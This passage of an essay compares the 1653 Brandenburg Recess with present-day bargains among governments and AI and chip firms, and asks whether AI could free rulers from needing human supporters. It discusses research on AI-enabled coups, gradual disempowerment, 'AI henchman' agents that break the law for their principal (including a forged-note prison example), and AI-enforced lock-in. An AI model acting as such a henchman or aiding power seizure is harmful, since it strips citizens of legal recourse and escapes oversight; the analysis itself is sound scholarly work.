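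Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) makes clear that the plaintiffs object to rivals settling the matter among themselves, not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These statements help the plaintiffs show that the executives wanted to slow down, but publicly agreeing with a competitor's essay is not obviously the same as making a deal with him.

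A waiver could become a side-bargain in which the largest companies gain some control over the pace of AI and the government protects them from lawsuits. Subscribers might get weaker products, and the largest companies might set standards that suit themselves at the expense of rivals outside the talks. The waiver Amodei described was narrow in subject, but the passage in the news report gives no time limit.

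Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A general slowdown could protect the company's lead, while limits on only the most advanced models could let competitors catch up. That lead is a good reason to have someone else set the terms, but it does not show that Amodei's concern is insincere.

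The dispute is unresolved. The government has not traded a waiver for anything, and the subscribers who say they would be the ones harmed have gone to court. Brandenburg's villagers could sue a lord but could not challenge the Recess itself.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

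The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the Pentagon argued that it need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This argument is serious because a government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, and a private company that can veto a lawful operation does not answer to them in the same way.

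Anthropic replied that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude a national-security risk (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

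On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also says the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

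This began as a dispute over procurement terms. A side-bargain would have required Anthropic to drop its conditions in return for the contract or some other favour, and Anthropic refused. If it had accepted, the people exposed to surveillance or autonomous weapons would have borne the risk without taking part in the talks. Anthropic's conditions might have protected these people, but only as long as the company wanted to keep those conditions. The Elector's protection of villagers had a similar weakness, since it depended largely on his interest in their taxes.

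The designation went further than a normal decision to buy from someone else, because it also restricted what other contractors could use. Some other AI companies may accept the Pentagon's terms now that they have seen the consequences of refusing. But the Pentagon has not seized Anthropic's models, and the company can still sell them elsewhere.

### Chip licences for a share of the sales

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China because China could use them for AI and military purposes. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from shipping China the H20, a less powerful chip designed to meet the export rules. The administration reversed this after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

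By late 2025 Nvidia could also sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told congressional investigators on 1 December 2026 that President Trump had asked for 50 percent, that he himself had suggested 15, and that Trump had decided on 25. Cameron (2026) reports the interview from the transcript in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

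According to Huang, Trump saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States. Huang called access to China "a big gift" to Nvidia and estimated that the market it had left was worth about $100 billion a year. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had criticized the earlier H20 deal, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". After Huang's interview, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had put national security up for sale.

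Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million lobbying campaign for the company's licences and spoke to officials several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Yet Meeks says Teter thought the government's share of H20 sales was illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). Meeks opposes the policy, and his account of Teter's views is second-hand. The administration then devised a 25 percent tariff for the later sales, according to The Intellectualist's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026), though Cameron calls the payment a licensing fee.

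The deal resembles a side-bargain more clearly than any of the other cases. The president got money, and a powerful company got a privilege that the law denied to exporters without a licence. If the chips strengthen China's army, the harm will fall on people who had no part in the talks. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, some of them to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. That figure comes from files that a House committee released on 19 November 2026.

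In 1653 the Elector needed the estates' consent to raise a tax, whereas Trump could restrict Nvidia's exports without the company's consent. Trump was therefore selling Nvidia permission to export, much as the Stuart kings of England sold monopolies. His deal with Nvidia also weakened American control over AI chips by sending them to a rival, while the Recess helped the Elector strengthen his own power.

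The revenue has been small. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter, but it had stopped shipping them by mid-November despite American approval (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If the 25 percent applied to all of that quarter's sales, the government's share was $600 million. On the same sales, Huang's first offer would have yielded $360 million and Trump's first demand $1.2 billion. The Elector's grant exceeded the yearly income of his own Brandenburg lands, but none of these sums would make a president noticeably less dependent on Congress for money.

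Trump has also suggested that the government could take a stake in Nvidia. White House officials took the idea seriously in early December, although Trump had not yet raised it with the company. Unlike the government's share of chip sales, which ends when shipments stop, a stake would last until the government sold it.

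## Would AI make a ruler less dependent on such bargains?

Governments bargain with companies like Anthropic partly because they cannot build the most capable models themselves. Similarly, Frederick William left the lords their courts because he could not easily replace them as judges. Later kings also needed nobles as officers and district councillors. If machines could have done this work, the Elector would have had less reason to respect the privileges of the people who did it. Several writers on AI think future rulers may be able to replace people with machines in this way.

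### Staff who can refuse

A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom can refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) regard this "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny. They fear that governments will replace it with AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts.

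They use "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its principal, the person it acts for, without regard to the law. An official who breaks the law for his superior risks prison or a lawsuit, but an AI agent does not, so a henchman would obey the law only when breaking it might get its principal into trouble. It would in effect weigh the ruler's gains against his expected losses, as the Elector did with his promises to the estates.

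O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prison. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived. A Brandenburg villager, by contrast, could take his lord to the Elector's courts.

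Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rose Hadshar also described how power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue and candidates compete to offer voters material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, explains that laws, elections and strikes could lose their force once even the largest projects no longer need people.

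Such a change could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and the running of the law. Competition with other states and the wish to save money would push governments to automate all of this. Rulers would also gain control, because AI officials that stay under control "do not form independent power bases".

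An AI councillor under his control would have appealed to Frederick II, who ordered the dismissal of Landräte for favouring their own estates. It could have applied the rules equally, and the villagers might have been glad of it. But officials use the same discretion to cheat as to refuse cruel orders, so it is hard to remove one through automation without also removing the other.

AI has already taken over one kind of government work on a large scale. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, too many for human censors to monitor alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin therefore adopted AI tools that scan posts and can remove them automatically. This is weak evidence about whether AI could replace more powerful supporters, though, because censors who delete posts have little to bargain with and much of this work could not have been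 done by hand.

### The manorial courts again

The earlier model of the Elector's promises, in which he counts a yearly loss as nine times its size, can show roughly how cheap substitutes for the lords would affect a bargain, though its numbers are still invented. Suppose that AI could do most of the lords' work, so that the Elector would lose less than the original 10 a year without their help.

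| Who can do the lords' work | Gain from breaking the promise (*g*) | Yearly loss (*c*) | Total future loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lords, or costly new judges | 30 | 10 | 90 | kept |
| AI, for a little over half of it | 30 | 4 | 36 | kept |
| AI, for most of it | 30 | 2 | 18 | broken |

The promise fails once the yearly loss drops below 3.33. AI would only have to replace two-thirds of the value of the lords' work to bring the ruler to that threshold, where he does equally well by keeping or breaking his word.

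The value of such a promise depends on how long the ruler will need the supporter who accepts it. A supporter might, for example, give up his political rights in return for a privilege worth 10 a year. If he expects to keep the privilege for ever, and discounts the future as the Elector does, it is worth 90 to him. If the ruler will be able to replace him after five years, it is worth only about 37. If the rights he gave up were worth 50 to him, he would have made a bad bargain, even though the ruler kept his word for five years.

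The ruler might also give no warning. If he broke the promise a year before the machines were ready, he would lose 10 in the first year and 2 in each later year, a total of 25.2 in today's terms. That would leave him a profit of 4.8. If he waited a year, the profit would be 12, which is worth 10.8 today. He would therefore do better to keep the promise until he no longer needed anyone.

Supporters who foresee this could demand their reward at once, or ask for property instead of a continuing favour. After 1811 many Junkers benefited from exchanging their villagers' labour services for land, which kept its value when the services ended. But a ruler with nothing to fear from his former supporters might take their property too.

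### Revenue without taxpayers

Frederick William hoped that income from crown property would free his heir from dependence on the estates. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government lives mainly on its own income, usually from oil. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to put governments and companies in a similar position. If their revenue comes from AI instead of people's work, they get no return on schooling, wages or support for the unemployed, so they stop paying for them. Control over AI, along with land and capital, could then matter more to a ruler than popular support.

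*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI use soon, while they still have a motive to look after their citizens. (A token is a small unit of text that a model reads or writes.) It overstates its evidence. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the two Gulf monarchies, since they have spent a good deal of their oil money on public jobs and services.

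According to Kulveit and colleagues, the government of a rentier state can still find it useful to buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite, even though it has its own income. Rulers with oil income therefore still bargain with their supporters, but they can choose more freely whom to pay. AI could make rulers less dependent on these bargains than oil has if it also replaced soldiers.

The token tax would help people who had lost their jobs, but it would also give the state income that makes it less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government which distributes AI-generated wealth no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, while they come to depend on its payments. A later government could repeal the payments and keep the tax, much as the Elector kept the contribution after the grant of 1653 had expired.

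### People a ruler would still need

AI companies are a useful test of whether AI makes an institution less dependent on people, because they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September" (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing by the company for that figure. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

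These figures are compatible because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures how often a person had to be involved. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code too, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. The need for human involvement matters more to a ruler, because an engineer who has to approve a change can refuse, regardless of who wrote it.

But a ruler might need far fewer such people. Engineers at Anthropic each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. AI might therefore shrink the winning coalition that a ruler has to reward, without eliminating it. A few dozen engineers could demand a lot for themselves, but they would have little reason to ask for anything for the public.

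The machines also need chips. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, estimate that eight A100 chips, which together may do as many calculations as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that rate, running them all year would cost $87,600. They noted that there were then too few chips to run more than a few million such systems. By their figures, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so after ten years the same capacity might cost between about $290 and $14,600 a year.

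Chips that match a brain's calculations may not be able to do its work, and the 2022 prices are old. Still, the estimate suggests that chips would limit a ruler most at the start, when he was also least sure of his machines. He would have to stay on good terms with the companies that make the chips and with the countries where those companies and their suppliers operate. Data centres also need constant electricity, and a ruler without allies might struggle to protect them from the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rival states.

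Suppliers and allies could use this dependence to protect themselves, but not necessarily anyone else. The Brandenburg nobles refused the Elector money for decades, but they seldom did so to help their villagers.

A ruler who dismisses his ministers may become dependent on whoever prepares his decisions. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) cites the Hongwu Emperor of China, who abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to take all executive power himself. There was too much work for one man, and real power tends to pass to the people who draft the decisions that an overworked ruler signs. A ruler who relied on AI would have the same problem, since properly checking a long legal or medical document means redoing much of the work. If the company that trained the model, or the engineers who maintained it, could influence what it drafted, he would still depend on them.

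Surveillance also has limits. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Jie (Jason) Lian points out that it does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, cite Iran, where cameras installed to detect women without a headscarf did not stop them from defying the dress code. The regime survived the uprising of January 2026 through extreme violence by armed men.

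Local officials can also use such a system for their own ends. China's central government built its Covid health codes for public health. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly used them to hide an embarrassment, switching depositors' codes to red to stop them from travelling to protest about a banking scandal.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better technology cannot solve the problem of false alarms. If a million people include ten real opponents, a system that is 99 percent accurate will find most of the ten and also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The arithmetic is right, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. With one error in 10,000, the system would flag about 100 innocent people, who could then be checked a second time. Their argument that people change their behaviour to escape detection is harder to answer.

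All these limits come from systems that assist human police and officials. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do the enforcing itself, which is what worries O'Keefe and Kulveit. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also find that AI creates pressures and opportunities under every type of government, rather than simply favouring autocracies.

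### Promises that machines could enforce

AI might instead make bargains easier to keep. The Brandenburg nobles paid first and had to trust the Elector to keep his side of the agreement. Economists call this exposure the hold-up problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) identifies it as an obstacle to cooperation between AI agents and develops ways for them to negotiate and sign contracts.

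Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further with a framework that enforces the agreed limits throughout an agent's dealings with a system, so neither party has to inspect or trust the other's agent. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) explains why someone might want to limit his own agent. If others can see that it cannot cheat, they can cooperate with its owner without knowing whether he is honest. This work is mostly about everyday economic dealings, where both sides can rely on a larger legal order. A ruler's promise is harder to secure because he may control that order.

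*Law-Following AI 3* (O'Keefe 2022) considers a case closer to politics, in which two companies agree to adopt common safety measures and share the profits from AGI. Each worries that the other's AI will later evade the deal, for example by secretly earning money and sending it straight to the shareholders. The companies could agree that all their advanced AI agents will obey the law and treat the deal as binding. A neutral inspector would check the agents, and neither side could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to it. O'Keefe concedes that this agreement would probably not prevent all evasion, but thinks it would make both sides more willing to sign.

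Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider much larger commitments. States that disagree could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give those systems the military means to enforce it. Digital copies can preserve the terms without error. If one system began to drift from its original goals, the institution enforcing the compromise could consult a freshly reset copy, or have many copies judge a question separately and follow the majority. They think an institution with uncontested military and economic power could last for millions of years this way. They say this might be feasible but don't predict that it will happen, and they assume that someone will first learn how to give AI systems reliable goals.

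In the model, a system that enforces a promise increases what the ruler loses by breaking it. Once AI has reduced the lords' value, the Elector gains 30 by abolishing their courts and loses only 18. If he would lose another 12 or more by disabling the system, he has no reason to abolish the courts. The system could therefore work even if he were able to disable it, but his supporters would have to set it up before they became replaceable.

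### Who would control the enforcing system?

A ruler who could retrain the system or switch it off would have promised very little. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that someone may alter a program after the other side has inspected it. It also cites work by Akbarpour and Li showing that the people who run a scheme may exploit it, as an auctioneer can with private information about the bids. Giving control to a neutral body helps only if the ruler cannot pressure it, and the Brandenburg estates had seen how little the Emperor did for them.

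Dividing control is more promising. If the ruler and his supporters each held part of what the system needed to run, neither could change it alone. Forethought's Intelsat plan similarly splits the computers and model weights among its members. The estates had a cruder version before 1653, when their own treasuries collected the taxes, but they lost it when the Elector built a second tax system beside theirs. A modern ruler might do the same by training another AI.

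*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what the United States could do if AI gave it a decisive advantage over its rivals. It would need to back up any promise not to use that advantage. It could send a costly signal, which is an action that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to take, or offer a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes the feared action difficult or impossible. Such a guarantee would have served the nobles better than the Elector's word, but a ruler has less reason to offer one as his advantage grows.

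Law-following AI would protect a wider group than the parties to a particular deal. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to bar agents from certain government jobs unless they reliably obey the law. They doubt that governments should simply avoid using AI agents, since citizens would miss out on better services and officials may need AI to supervise other AI. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI recorded their ideas in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), without claiming that they agreed.

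How much this would help outsiders depends on the law. Some of the Recess favoured villagers, and a law-following official would have made every landlord grant the rent reductions that Article 36 required. But he would also have jailed every villager who failed to prove a suit against his lord, and returned every runaway serf whom the rules allowed a lord to reclaim. Brandenburg's villagers did better than the law prescribed because so many people, lords included, ignored it, and perfect enforcement would surely have been a disaster for those in the Uckermark.

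AI could also have made the settlement permanent. A revolution and a democratic parliament eventually took away the lords' courts and estate districts. If the Elector and the nobles could have entrusted their agreement to a system that nobody could overthrow, later generations could not have escaped it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see this danger and suggest that a lasting institution could stay open to a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. They also think permanence might be good for some basic human rights. But the founders would decide who could vote, and villagers had no seat in the negotiations of 1653.

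### Evidence for either view

The case for AI as a substitute would be stronger if governments cut their police, tax and court staff sharply and still got the same work done. If officials then went on strike or refused an order and the work was barely disrupted, that would be stronger evidence still. DeepMind's 88 percent is worth following for the same reason, especially if the people who remain only approve what AI proposes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. The closest parallel to the model would be a group losing privileges soon after machines took over its work.

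Evidence against the idea that AI makes rulers less dependent on such bargains would include rulers who automate their administrations but keep making concessions to the same people, or whose plans fail because a chip supplier or an ally withdraws. Continued heavy spending on loyal soldiers would also suggest that machines had not replaced them.

Testing whether AI can make bargains enforceable requires different evidence. An AI system would have to keep to an agreement against its owner's wishes, when the owner had much to gain from breaking it and had tried to retrain or replace the system. Outside inspectors would also have to confirm that the system in use was the one they had examined. The agreement would be shown to protect people who had not signed it only if one of them successfully invoked it against the signatories or voted to change its terms.
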